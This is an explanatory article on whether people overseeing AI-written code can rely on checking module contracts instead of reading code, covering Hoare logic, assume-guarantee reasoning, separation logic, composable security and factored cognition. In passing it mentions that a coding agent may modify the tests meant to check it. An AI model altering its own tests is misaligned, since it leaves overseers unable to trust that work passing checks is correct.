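# Can overseers check AI-written software by verifying module interfaces instead of whole systems?

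## What does it mean to check software by its interfaces?

Large programs consist of modules, parts that a programmer can write, replace and check separately from the rest. A shop's website might have one module for customer records and another for sending email. Each module has an interface, which is everything about it that other modules may rely on. The email module's interface could be a single operation that takes an address and the text of a message. How the module queues messages or retries after a failure is not part of the interface, so programmers working on other modules can ignore it.

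Checking software by its interfaces means judging each module by a short statement of what it guarantees, without reading the code inside it. This matters more now that AI systems write code faster than people can read it. The overseer, the person or team who must decide whether that code may go into use, would have far less to read if they could trust interface checks.

The hope of using a module without knowing its internals is much older than AI-written code. In the 1970s, David Parnas argued for "information hiding", the rule that a module should conceal the design decisions most likely to change. *Making components contract aware* (1999), by Beugnard, Jézéquel and colleagues, described the long-standing hope that software components would work predictably for people who do not know what goes on inside them. Under the usual definition, given in *Multilevel Contracts for Trusted Components*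 (2010), a component has written terms at its interfaces and depends on nothing in its surroundings beyond what it declares. An overseer who checks only the interfaces therefore relies on the absence of hidden dependencies as well as on the written terms.

### A contract for moving money

A specification is a statement, in words or formal logic, of what software must do. For an interface, it is often a contract made up of preconditions, which the caller must meet, and postconditions, which the module guarantees if the preconditions are met. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) describes contracts more generally, as assumptions about how a component will be used by its environment and guarantees that hold under such use.

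Suppose a bank asks an AI system for a module that moves money between accounts. Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, worked through such a case, and a simplified version fits in a few lines. The interface has one operation, transfer(user, source, target, amount). Its preconditions are:

- The user owns the source account.
- The source and the target are different accounts.
- The amount is a positive whole number no larger than the source's balance.

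Its postconditions are:

- The source's balance falls by the amount.
- The target's balance rises by the amount.
- Every other balance stays as it was.

The second precondition prevents an error when the source and destination are the same account. If a module reads both old balances before writing either new one, then moving 50 from an account holding 100 into the same account makes it write 50, then overwrite that with 150.

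An overseer can also derive facts that the contract does not list. A transfer lowers one balance by the amount, raises another by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged, so the bank's total stays the same. Farchi built the case study around this "conservation invariant" (a condition that every operation preserves). The AI-generated program for one-time transfers was 106 lines of Python. Adding scheduled and recurring transfers increased it to 265 lines, but the invariant and its proof needed no change. In Farchi's method, people deliberately leave the code unread and focus their effort on the specification.

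### Types, tests and proofs

How much an overseer learns from an interface depends on what stands behind it.

The weakest kind of interface specifies only types, meaning the kinds of data that go in and come out. The transfer operation takes a user, two accounts and a number. In many languages a compiler checks this automatically, without any work from the overseer, and rules out mistakes such as passing a name where the amount belongs. It rules out little else. A module that accepts the right kinds of data and then does nothing will pass, and so will one that sends every payment to the same unrelated account.

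A stronger interface has a contract and tested behaviour, which means somebody runs the module on chosen inputs and compares the results with the postconditions. Farchi's simulation added up all balances before and after every transfer and would have stopped if the totals differed. Farchi saw that this check might never have failed only because no run had taken a path that would break the invariant. So he asked the AI what a run must exercise for the invariant to count as covered. It returned five obligations, including successful transfers, transfers that fail for lack of funds, and steps containing several transfers at once. Farchi reviewed the list and judged it adequate, and an AI-written program then reported 100% coverage. AI produced the code, the checklist and the measuring program, and a human closely read only the checklist.

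*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) gives less reason to trust tested behaviour. It describes a healthcare practice's business platform that coding agents built for an operator who had no formal software training and could not realistically have reviewed the source. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so it left out checks that had silently stopped running. The operator learned to recreate a failure deliberately and see whether the test detected it. This is a single case, but the problems are not specific to healthcare.

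The strongest kind of interface is one whose behaviour has been proved. A machine-checked proof shows that the software meets a formal specification for every input the specification allows, and a small checking program verifies each step of the proof. However, the proof cannot reveal that the specification itself is wrong. When Farchi had the AI write the transfer contract in Z, a formal notation, the first version named the users but never tied the source account to its stated owner, so a user could have debited somebody else's account. The proof that transfers keep the total balance unchanged still succeeded, because an unauthorised transfer doesn't change the total either. Farchi found the gap by reading the contract.

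Moreover, Farchi's proof is about the specification and does not establish that the Python program follows it, a step he acknowledges the method leaves to the AI. In the case study, the contract was proved, but the code was only tested.

The same four faults in a transfer module show how the strengths differ. The last column assumes a machine-checked proof of the code itself.

| Does the check expose the fault? | Types only | Tested behaviour | Proved behaviour |
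| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A caller passes a name as the amount | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The module debits the source and never credits the target | No | Yes, on almost any test | Yes |
| The module miscalculates for one rare amount | No | Only if a test tries that amount | Yes |
| The contract omits the ownership rule | No | Only if a tester thinks of it independently | No |

Contracts can also omit whole subjects. Engineers commonly sort contracts into four levels: syntax, behaviour, synchronisation (what happens when calls overlap) and quality of service, such as speed. The transfer contract covers only the first two. If two transfers of 80 start at the same moment from an account holding 100, both may pass the balance check. A fuller contract would cover this case but would be longer and harder to read. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), which proposes having AI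 assemble software from human-certified modules, lists contracts that are both human-readable and machine-enforceable among its unsolved research problems.

### The reading budget

Checking interfaces is attractive mainly because there is much less to read. At 300 lines an hour, a reader would need about 3,333 hours, or 83 working weeks of 40 hours, to read a program of a million lines (both figures are round numbers for illustration). If the program is divided into 200 modules of 5,000 lines, each with a 100-line interface, the interfaces total 20,000 lines and take about 67 hours to read. Formal contracts are denser than ordinary code, so the reader might slow to 30 lines an hour. Reading the interfaces would then take about 667 hours, a fifth of the time needed to read the whole program.

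This budget doesn't include time for checking how the modules behave together. Two hundred modules form 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. At ten minutes per pair, an overseer would need about 3,317 hours to check them all, which would wipe out the saving. A fault that appears only when three modules interact could be in any of 1,313,400 trios.

Nobody proposes to inspect every pair of modules, because most modules in a well-designed program never interact directly, and contracts are meant to make pairwise inspection unnecessary. If each module meets its postconditions and each caller meets the preconditions, the two should fit together. The 67-hour figure depends on their fitting together, and on the overseer knowing which modules are independent. Two modules that never call each other may still share a database or a clock.

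### Review capacity in 2026

Many organisations already cannot spare the 3,333 hours. Programmers normally submit each change for a colleague to read before it joins the main program. Meta calls such a change a "diff"; it is usually called a pull request elsewhere. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reported that the significant lines of code in each diff merged by a human rose by 105.9% in a year. Diffs per developer per month rose by 51%, and the company attributes more than 80% of that rise to AI agents. If the two averages described the same set of changes, each developer would be producing about three times as many lines as a year before (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Over the same period, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting.

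Meta is unusually large, but the trend is less unusual. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026), published in the newsletter of the developer-productivity company DX, relays Meta's figures and adds that the median pull request in DX's own data grew by 64%. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. Reviewers may also be reading less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked open-source AI projects and found that human reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines had dropped by roughly half since early 2024. Comment counts are only an indirect measure of how closely people read. Reviewers may comment less because the small mistakes are gone, and *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*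 (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) did find reviewers turning towards design and intent.

An organisation could require a human to read every line, but *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) points out that this caps the output of AI agents at the speed of human review. Meta instead sorts changes by risk. Its RADAR system combines fixed rules, a machine-learned risk score and an AI reviewer, and it lets low-risk changes through with little or no human reading. When the paper was written, RADAR had reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Engineers later reverted these changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and production incidents were one-fiftieth as common. Most of that gap may exist because RADAR selects safer changes, and Adams and colleagues warn that the assignment was not random. RADAR still sends riskier changes to people. Interface checking is more ambitious,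 because it would spare the overseer from reading the insides of important modules as well.

There is a precedent for checking software without reading all of it. Programmers once wrote machine instructions by hand, but after the FORTRAN compiler of 1957 began to generate them, checking every instruction became less practical. Ferris and Bonilla trace how, over the following decades, assurance came to rely on standard test suites, proofs about compilers and eventually compilers with verified correctness. They caution that the analogy is imperfect, because a compiler translates a precise text, whereas a coding agent has to guess at vague intentions and may modify the tests meant to check it.

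### Factored cognition

Before AI agents wrote much code, researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, were already working on a more general version of this plan, called factored cognition. *Factored Cognition*, by the research nonprofit Ought, defines it as breaking sophisticated thinking into many small and mostly independent tasks. In Ought's thought experiment, you have 15 minutes to answer a hard question, but you can hand out up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. Every copy then gets 100 copies of its own. Factored cognition is a central part of Paul Christiano's Iterated Distillation and Amplification, in which a machine-learning system learns to imitate the whole group of helpers and then serves as the helper in the next, larger group.

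The hope for safety is that a person can judge each small piece even when nobody can judge the whole. A harmful result would then have to come from steps that people had reviewed and endorsed. Interface checking applies this hope to programs. The pieces are modules, and a person judges each one against a contract that specifies what it is supposed to do.

Ought tried the idea on programming in 2018. As Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans recount in *Solving math problems by relay*, 103 volunteer programmers took turns on 40 mathematical puzzles, each working for ten minutes with the shared notes and code before a stranger took over. They solved four puzzles in 48 hours of combined work. On one puzzle, a one-line bug remained after 41 people had worked on the program, none of whom had time to understand enough of it to find the bug.

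The players were beginners at this way of working, many problems got only a few turns, and Goldhaber and Evans drew no firm conclusion. The relay was also a poor imitation of modular design, because people inherited half-finished work without a contract. More relevantly, one participant recalled that progress came easily when the next step was something like "write a fast test for prime numbers", which a newcomer could do in ten minutes without understanding the puzzle. Such a test is a module with a clear interface. Another commenter said that finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the code.

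A later experiment, which Ought wrote up in January 2020, came closer to an overseer's job. Participants judged short arguments for claims about movie reviews, but each saw only one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. They caught some of the invalid arguments by spotting an implausible step, but they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid. Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

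### Wentworth and Vendrov on parts and wholes

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the plan has a deeper problem than its participants' lack of practice. Wentworth understands how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor, how to write a compiler for it, and how to program and train a neural network on top, but this doesn't mean he understands what goes on inside the trained network. He concludes that well-understood parts joined in a well-understood way can still make a system that nobody understands. He argues the same about safety. Someone could confirm that every logic gate in a computer does exactly what it should and still do almost nothing to stop the program running on those gates from behaving maliciously. The smaller the pieces, the more of the problem lies in joining them.

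In the gate example, checking the gates cannot distinguish a harmless program from a malicious one, because both can run on the same gates and every gate meets its contract in both cases. It is less obvious whether the same limit applies to software modules. A gate's contract is about voltages, while the transfer contract is about money and ownership, which matter to the bank.

Ivan Vendrov replied that supporters of factored cognition need not deny any of this. They claim that people can choose to combine understandable pieces into an understandable whole, and do so all the time. Vendrov's examples were semiconductor factories, military operations involving millions of people, and the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which has tens of millions of lines of code. On this view, joining the pieces takes a large, well-coordinated engineering effort, and the more serious worry is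 that equally powerful systems that nobody understands may be easier to build.

Linux is good evidence that a huge program can stay manageable, but weaker evidence for leaving code unread, since its maintainers read the code inside the parts they maintain. Another participant in the discussion doubted that anyone understands such systems well enough to give solid guarantees.

Another commenter suggested that quite a large network of safe components might stay safe as a whole if the interfaces are good, with few strange interactions. Wentworth accepted this as a good description of his position, though he regards ordinary language as a leaky interface that loses much of what people mean. He and Vendrov agree that the central problem is getting from the properties of the parts to the properties of the whole. Vendrov would call this engineering more than research, while Wentworth considers it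 a hard, open research problem.

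## When does checking each module prove something about the whole program?

Since 1969, computer scientists have had a precise way to prove claims about a whole program from claims about its parts, for simple programs that run one step at a time. Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the notation P {Q} R, which means that if the statement P is true before program Q starts, the statement R will be true when Q finishes. P is a precondition and R a postcondition, so each claim is a small contract. Hoare's rules for deriving new claims from old ones became known as Hoare logic.

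Two kinds of rule are enough to join modules. Under the rule of composition, if the first program's postcondition is the same as the second's precondition, then running the first and then the second leads from the first's precondition to the second's postcondition. The rules of consequence allow a proof to replace a postcondition with anything it implies, and a precondition with anything that implies it. So the contracts of two modules don't have to match exactly, as long as the first module's postcondition implies the second's precondition.

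### Joining two contracts

Suppose module f takes a whole number x and returns a whole number r. Its contract requires x ≥ 0 and ensures r ≥ x + 1. Module g takes a number y and requires y ≥ 1, perhaps because it splits a bill into y instalments. The program passes f's result to g. An overseer can show that this is safe without opening either module:

1. The caller of f makes sure that x ≥ 0.
2. By f's postcondition, r ≥ x + 1.
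3. Since x is at least 0, x + 1 is at least 1, so r ≥ 1.
4. The program uses r as y, so y ≥ 1, which is what g requires.

If we weaken f's postcondition to r ≥ x, f may return 0 when x is 0. Step 3 then fails, and g may have to split a bill into zero instalments. The new contract still looks reasonable, since it requires that f's result is never smaller than its input. An overseer who reviewed the two contracts separately could easily approve both.

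The failed step doesn't prove that the program has a bug. The code inside f might always return x + 1, in which case g never receives a zero. But an AI agent could later rewrite f to return x, which f's contract allows, and the program could then fail in g even though nobody had changed g.

Checks of this kind take much less time than checking every pair of modules. The earlier example of 200 modules had 19,900 pairs, but if each module calls five others, one contract has to imply another in only 1,000 places. Checking these at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, on top of the 667 hours for reading the contracts, and a machine could check the proofs.

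Hoare acknowledged that his rules assume evaluating an expression has no side effects, don't cover programs that run in parallel, and don't prove that a program ever finishes. P {Q} R describes the result only if Q finishes, so a transfer module that runs forever satisfies every postcondition.

### Replacing one module with another

Hoare also noted that a programmer who has proofs for the parts may always replace a subroutine with another that meets the same criterion. This is a large part of why interface checking is attractive for AI-written code. An agent can rewrite a module overnight, and the overseer would only have to know that the new version meets the old contract.

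The new version often has its own contract. In *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994), Barbara Liskov and Jeannette Wing showed that such a replacement is safe if it requires no more than the old module and ensures at least as much. For example, a replacement for f could also accept negative numbers and ensure r ≥ |x| + 1. Every caller that satisfied the old precondition also satisfies the new one, and every conclusion that callers drew from the old postcondition still follows. A replacement that required x ≥ 5 would be unsafe even if it ensured more, because callers could still pass smaller values that the old contract allowed.

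Liskov and Wing added the condition that a replacement module must not let data change over time in ways the original made impossible. Suppose an account module has no way to reopen a closed account, and another module relies on this when it deletes the records of closed accounts. A new version of the account module adds a "reopen" operation. All the old operations still meet their contracts, but a customer can now reopen an account whose records are gone. Under Liskov and Wing's condition, the new version is not a valid replacement, because it lets a closed account become open again.

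### Modules that run at the same time

When modules run at the same time, what one does partway through its work can affect the others. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) gives the example of a module that reads a shared register while something else is still writing to it. The module could read nonsense, even a value of the wrong type. A precondition can't prevent this because it only applies when the module starts, and the reader and writer have to follow a protocol the whole time.

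Abadi and Lamport therefore describe each module by a guarantee that it keeps under an assumption about its environment, which includes all the other modules. Assume-guarantee reasoning means proving that each module keeps its guarantee if its surroundings meet its assumptions, then proving that they do. Their Composition Principle states what someone must show to conclude that a whole system guarantees M as long as the outside world satisfies E:

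- Every module keeps its own guarantee whenever its own assumption holds.
- Every module's assumption follows from E together with the guarantees of the modules.
- The guarantees of all the modules together imply M.

The code inside the modules matters only for whether they keep their guarantees. An overseer can use the interfaces alone, without reading the code, to check whether the assumptions follow and whether the guarantees together imply M. Until both are checked, verifying every module does not prove that the system satisfies M.

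Abadi and Lamport immediately point out a problem with the principle, which is that its reasoning is circular. It uses the guarantees to show that the assumptions hold, and the assumptions to show that the guarantees hold. Sometimes this circularity is harmless. Suppose two modules exchange signals. The first guarantees that it never sends a 1, assuming that it never receives a 2. The second guarantees that it never sends a 2, assuming that it never receives a 1. Each guarantee is the other module's assumption, so the principle correctly implies that neither signal ever appears.

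The same reasoning fails for contracts that say "eventually" instead of "never". The first module guarantees that it will eventually send a 1, assuming that it eventually receives a 2, and the second guarantees that it will eventually send a 2, assuming that it eventually receives a 1. These contracts don't ensure that either signal ever appears, because both modules meet them even if each waits for the other's signal before sending its own. A bank could build this by accident, with a payment module that waits for the ledger's confirmation and a ledger that waits for the payment module to release the money.

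The difference is that a promise that something will "never" happen, if broken, is broken at a first moment. If any module sent a forbidden signal, one such signal would have to be the first. Its sender would have received nothing forbidden before then, so the sender's contract would still have applied and ruled the signal out. This argument doesn't work for a promise that a signal will "eventually" come, because that promise is not broken at any particular moment, since the signal could still come however long the wait has been.

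Computer scientists call requirements that nothing bad happens *safety* properties, and requirements that something good eventually happens *liveness* properties. Abadi and Lamport report that, for most ways of describing and composing systems, circular reasoning is sound when every assumption and guarantee is a safety property. Safety properties alone aren't enough for an overseer, because a banking system that does nothing would satisfy them all without ever delivering a payment. Their main theorem allows the guarantees to include liveness, as long as the assumptions are safety properties. For example, a ledger's specification may guarantee that the ledger eventually answers every request it receives, but it may not include the assumption that some other module will eventually act.

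A circular argument can fail even when it uses only safety properties, if the contracts are worded carelessly. A contract might require only that the guarantee holds if the assumption does. A module can then break its guarantee first and still satisfy the contract, as long as its environment breaks the assumption later. Two faulty modules could each satisfy their contracts because of the other's fault. In *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), Abadi and Lamport ruled this out by requiring the guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption.

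Some sound rules cannot prove every true property of a combined system. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) showed this for several circular rules. A system may therefore have the required property even when a module-by-module proof fails.

Lamport later became sceptical of the whole approach, and titled his 1998 paper *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*. He argued that unless each module uses only its own variables, verifying one requires assumptions about the others. Someone has to invent and check those assumptions, and the remaining steps are at best the same ones that a direct proof of the whole system would need. In his experience, the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the detailed description, and he didn't expect any method to change that. He expected the proof for a 1,900-line hardware protocol to be about 1,500 times as long as the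 proof for a 50-line algorithm.

Lamport allowed two exceptions, and AI-written modules fit both. Splitting the proof is worthwhile when a computer does much of the work, and it is unavoidable when a module will be used in several systems, because nobody can examine the rest of each system in advance. Lamport also counted the total work in a proof, whereas the overseer is short of reading time. If machines write and check the proof, it can be longer overall and still leave a person with less to read.

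### Keeping modules out of each other's data

All these arguments depend on modules not disturbing each other's data. Lamport's version of the circular rule, for instance, requires the modules to change separate sets of variables. The transfer contract has a clause requiring every other balance to stay the same. But it doesn't mention customers' addresses or the log of past payments, so a transfer module could scramble them and still meet its contract. Nobody could list everything that a module leaves alone, and the list would grow with every new module.

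Separation logic, an extension of Hoare logic, solves this problem for computer memory. O'Hearn (2019), in *Separation Logic*, describes how he, John Reynolds and others developed it. A specification mentions only the memory cells that a piece of code uses, which O'Hearn calls its footprint, and every other cell stays the same automatically. The rule behind this is the frame rule. In the now usual notation, with braces around the conditions, it reads:

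from {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ F} C {Q ∗ F}

The star means "and separately". P ∗ F is true when one part of memory satisfies P and another, non-overlapping part satisfies F. F, the frame, is whatever else the program needs to stay true while C runs. The lecture notes *Software Specification*, from the University of Lisbon, add the condition that C must not modify any variables that appear in F. In their example, a command changes the cell at x from 0 to 2, and a separate cell at y holds 0. The proof about x doesn't involve y, but the frame rule extends it to show that y still holds 0 afterwards.

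The word "separate" matters because two names can refer to the same cell, which programmers call aliasing. Aliasing caused the bank's error. When an account transferred money to itself, "source" and "target" named the same balance, so the original contract needed an extra precondition to forbid such transfers. In separation logic, "the source holds 100 ∗ the target holds 100" is false when the two are the same account, so the ordinary precondition already excludes the error.

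O'Hearn illustrates the frame rule with a routine that deletes a tree-shaped data structure. It deletes the left branch, then the right branch, and finally the root. Its specification is only that there is a tree before it runs and nothing afterwards. The proof of correctness requires that deleting the left branch leaves the right one unchanged, which follows from the frame rule. Without the rule, the specification would have to state what the routine does not change.

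Because the branches are separate, the two deletions can also run at the same time. The rule for parallel code gives each process its own piece of memory, so a proof can treat the processes independently. A proof for the two simultaneous transfers of 80 from an account holding 100 would fail, because both transfers need the memory cell with the account's balance and the rule cannot give it to both. Someone would first have to add a mechanism for taking turns.

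Facebook's Infer tool, which builds on separation logic, finds thousands of bugs a month before the code reaches users, though it checks weaker properties than full correctness. In most software, however, programmers take separation for granted. *Local Reasoning Can Help Prove Correctness*, from the programmers' association ACCU, lists "implicit global assumptions" as part of what an interface conveys, alongside its preconditions and postconditions. One such assumption is that two parameters don't refer to the same object. An overseer who reads only the written contract will miss this assumption unless the programming language or a tool enforces it.

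### A leak by subtraction

Some properties of a system don't follow from any check on its modules taken one at a time. Suppose a company wants to keep each employee's pay private, and gives two reporting modules the contract "publish totals only". One module publishes a department's total pay, 612,000. The other publishes the total without the manager, 540,000, for a comparison of non-managerial pay. Both meet their contract. But anyone who sees both reports can subtract one from the other:

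612,000 − 540,000 = 72,000

That is the manager's pay.

The problem remains even if the contract states what the company wanted more directly, instead of using "publish totals only" as a stand-in. Suppose it requires that a reader of the module's report cannot work out anybody's pay. In a department of several people, neither total reveals anyone's pay by itself, so both modules meet this contract too. The privacy of each person's pay is a global property, a requirement on the whole system that no single module can satisfy alone.

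Computer security researchers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to build systems for classified information out of parts they had already shown to be secure. Daryl McCullough addressed it in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). A later report he co-wrote, *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), contains a small worked example. The report calls a system "deducibility secure" if nothing that public users see lets them rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

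System A in the example receives secret messages and also sends them at unpredictable times. At some point it sends a public "stop" message, then publicly reports whether the total number of secret messages it had received and sent was odd or even. On its own, A is secure, because a public user who sees "odd" learns nothing about the inputs. A may or may not have sent an extra message that changed the result. System B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" instead of sending it.

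Suppose A and B are connected so that A's secret messages go to B, B's go to A, and "stop" passes from A to B. Every message between them adds one to each module's count, so if no secret message comes from outside, the counts are equal and the announcements match. But if A and B exchange three messages and one more reaches A from outside, A counts four and announces "even", while B counts three and announces "odd". A public user can tell from the mismatch that somebody outside put in a secret message.

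This is the same subtraction as in the payroll example. A's messages protected the inputs by adding an unknown number to the count. B's count contains the same unknown number, so subtracting one announcement from the other cancels it out.

### Why secrecy differs from other requirements

The Composition Principle doesn't apply to secrecy, as McLean explained in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994). Safety and liveness properties concern one run of a program at a time. A complete record of a single run is enough to tell whether a balance ever went negative or whether a request got its answer. Secrecy is a property of the whole set of possible runs, because a run's public output gives nothing away only if other secrets could have led to the same output.

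So code can meet a secure specification and still leak. Suppose a specification lets a module display any digit from 0 to 9, whatever the secret data are. If all ten digits really are possible every time, the display reveals nothing about the data. An AI agent then writes a module that always displays the last nonzero digit of the manager's secret salary. The specification allows every run of this module, so a run-by-run proof that the code meets the specification would succeed. McLean's own example is a system that copies secret input to a public output one step later.

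Like secrecy, average response time over all possible executions is a requirement of this type. Abadi and Lamport note that their framework cannot express it, although it can express an average within one long execution. That substitute may be good enough for speed, but McLean saw no equally convenient substitute for secrecy.

How the parts connect also matters. McLean found that several security properties survive when one system feeds its output into the next without feedback, but that feedback often destroys them. A and B have feedback, since they send messages in both directions. Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, pointed out that if the parts that handle secrets have no connection to the parts that handle public data, the whole system satisfies most such properties without a separate proof. It is easy to misjudge whether parts are connected. The payroll modules,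 for example, never exchange a message, but both read the same salaries and both publish.

### Definitions that survive composition

Security researchers responded by looking for stronger definitions. Brackin and colleagues trace the leak to B's handling of "stop", which affects B's public behaviour differently when a secret input comes immediately before it. A property called restrictiveness forbids this. If two states of a system look the same to public users, the same public input must lead to states that also look the same. The system must also be able to produce matching public outputs from both states, and the resulting states must look the same.

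Brackin and colleagues prove that connecting two restrictive systems always gives a restrictive system, so an overseer could check each part separately and know that the whole is secure in this sense. But this definition of security is more demanding. It rules out systems like B, which are secure by themselves, and it applies only to systems that can accept any input at any time. McLean proposed a simpler property, separability, which is also preserved when systems are connected with feedback.

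Cryptographers went further because their protocols run on open networks alongside other protocols that nobody can list in advance. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) builds on an established way of defining security, which compares a real protocol with an imagined ideal process. In the ideal process, everyone hands their data to a perfectly trustworthy party, who computes the results and gives each person theirs. The real protocol is secure if attackers can damage it only in ways they could also damage the ideal process.

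The hard part is comparing the real protocol with the ideal process. In an earlier definition, an outside observer called the environment chose the inputs before the run and saw the outputs afterwards. Some natural protocols meet this definition but fail when just two copies run at once, because an attacker can use one copy against the other. Canetti instead lets the environment exchange information with the attacker throughout the run. If no such environment can tell the real protocol from the ideal process, the protocol is *universally composable*. It stays secure alongside any number of other protocols, including copies of itself. Proofs become harder, because a standard technique, rewinding part of the interaction and trying again, no longer works.

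Whether security composes depends on how it is defined. Under a strong enough definition, an overseer can carry results about the parts over to the whole. But the guarantee can be no better than the ideal process. The ideal process for the first payroll module is a trustworthy party who announces 612,000, and for the second it is one who announces 540,000. If both modules are universally composable, together they will reveal nothing more than these two parties would, but those two announcements reveal the manager's pay.

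Either someone has to look at both reports together and decide that the company must not publish both, or the company could route all published totals through a single module that blocks any total that would expose someone's data. The privacy rule would then be part of that module's contract, but the module would have to keep a record of everything it had published and check combinations of three or more totals as well as pairs.

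### Are verified modules "correct by construction"?

Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that if every component has been proved to meet a "shared specification", the combined system is "guaranteed correct by construction". Tests don't carry over to the whole system in this way. Most bugs today, he writes, are at the boundaries between components, and passing tests on two components are no evidence that they work together. He argues that AI is making proofs easy enough to produce that basic software can be rebuilt layer by layer from verified components.

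A commenter discussing the essay on Lobsters, a link-sharing site for programmers, called this a mistake, arguing that two pieces of code can each provably satisfy their own local properties and still interact in a way that violates a global property. The commenter considered such interactions one of the most common reasons verified code fails in production, but gave no figures, and referred to examples collected by Pamela Zave, known for her research on features that clash when combined. Another participant wondered whether de Moura had in mind a global specification that all the components refer to.

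Combining the proofs depends on reading "shared specification" as a single specification that both proofs use. Take a compressor and a decompressor, the two halves of the library that an AI agent verified in de Moura's main example. Suppose one proof shows that the compressor always turns its input into a valid file in a published format, which is the shared specification, and another shows that the decompressor recovers the original from every valid file in that format. Then compressing and decompressing any data returns the original, even if the two programs were written by people who never spoke to each other. If each program were instead verified against its own description of the format, both proofs could be correct and the decompressor could still fail to read the compressor's files.

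De Moura is right about a given property of the whole system when all of the following hold:

- The property concerns single runs, as safety and liveness properties do, or it has a definition that survives composition.
- Someone has stated the property and proved that the guarantees of the modules together imply it.
- Each module's assumptions follow from the other modules' guarantees and from facts about the outside world, by reasoning that is either not circular or circular only in a way that is sound.
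- The modules share data only in ways that their contracts cover.

Under these conditions, nobody has to test the combined modules or read the code inside them to establish that property.

Overseers need to keep checking a proof's assumptions about the outside world. Hillel Wayne points out in *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things newsletter, 2025) that most proofs have the form "assuming Y, then X". Y often includes the assumptions that an outside service will keep its data format, that nothing else is changing the same variables, and that any unverified code the program calls is correct. Any of these can stop being true after the software goes into use, and the proof then no longer guarantees X.

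The Lobsters commenter's objection holds whenever each module is proved only against its own local specification. Even if those proofs are correct, no one has derived the global property from them, and it may be false. The objection also holds for secrecy under a shared specification, unless the modules satisfy something like restrictiveness or universal composability and the specification itself reveals no secrets.

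De Moura's next sentence is therefore too strong in saying that one can verify each piece independently and know that the whole is sound. One also needs a proof that the property wanted of the whole program follows from the pieces' contracts. For f and g, that proof was one line of arithmetic about their two contracts. No such proof exists for the payroll modules, because their contracts don't imply that the manager's pay stays private.

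## Do module boundaries in real codebases hide what they should?

Reasoning from contracts works only if the contracts cover every way that modules affect one another. How easily a program can meet that condition depends on where its designers put the module boundaries. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing the same small program and argued that one hides far more than the other.

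The program makes a keyword index. It reads lines of text and prints every "circular shift" of every line, in alphabetical order. A circular shift moves words from the front of the line to the back, so "red brick house" also appears as "brick house red" and "house red brick". A reader can then look up the line under any of its words.

Parnas expected most programmers to make each processing step a module. An input module stores the lines in memory, packing four characters into each machine word. A shifting module builds a table of where each shift starts, an alphabetising module sorts that table, and an output module prints the result. These modules communicate through shared tables, so the layout of the tables is a large part of their interface.

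In Parnas's alternative, each module hides a design decision. Only the line-storage module depends on how the program stores its text. Other modules call its functions, for example to get the third character of the second word of line 7. The shifting module offers similar functions, as if it held a complete list of shifts. Calls to them work the same way whether the module stores that list or computes each character on request.

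Parnas then listed five decisions that programmers might want to change later, and worked out which modules each change would affect:

| Likely change | Modules affected if each step is a module | Modules affected if each module hides a decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new input format | Input | Input |
| Not keeping all lines in main memory | All | Line storage |
| Not packing four characters to a word | All | Line storage |
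| Storing the shifts in full instead of indexing them | Shifting, alphabetising, output | Shifting |
| Alphabetising gradually instead of all at once | Alphabetising, output | Alphabetising |

Parnas used this comparison to argue for information hiding, which also helps overseers. When each step is a module, a reader has to know how the other modules work to understand some features of the shared tables, so nobody can judge the output module from its interface alone.

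Parnas offered no measurements to show that his design was easier to understand, and he called that claim a subjective judgement. His example was also small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two. Although he was trying to hide design decisions, he later found that he had exposed one by mistake. The shifting module's interface specified the order in which the shifts would be listed, which ruled out a version that produces them alphabetically and leaves the alphabetising module with nothing to do.

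### How far a change can spread

MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006) later measured boundaries in much larger programs. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* maps the dependencies between source files in Linux and the Mozilla web browser. One of its measures, propagation cost, is the share of a program's files that a change to an average file could affect, directly or through a chain of dependencies. If file A calls B and B calls C, a change to C could affect both A and B.

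The first public version of Mozilla, which Netscape had developed as a commercial product, had a propagation cost of about 17%, compared with about 5% for a version of Linux of similar size. Each had roughly 1,700 files, so a change to an average file could reach around 290 files in Mozilla and 85 in Linux. Later in 1998, Mozilla's developers redesigned it to be more modular, and its propagation cost fell below 3%, lower than that of Linux. It was still a web browser, so its function can't have required the earlier level of dependency between files.

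Many programs never get such a redesign. In *Hidden Structure*, Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak (2013) examined a large sample of software releases and found that most had a single large "core", a group of files that all depend on one another directly or indirectly. An overseer can't check a core's modules one by one from the bottom up, because each module depends on the others. Any proof from their contracts has to be circular, and is therefore subject to the restrictions on circular reasoning that Abadi and Lamport described.

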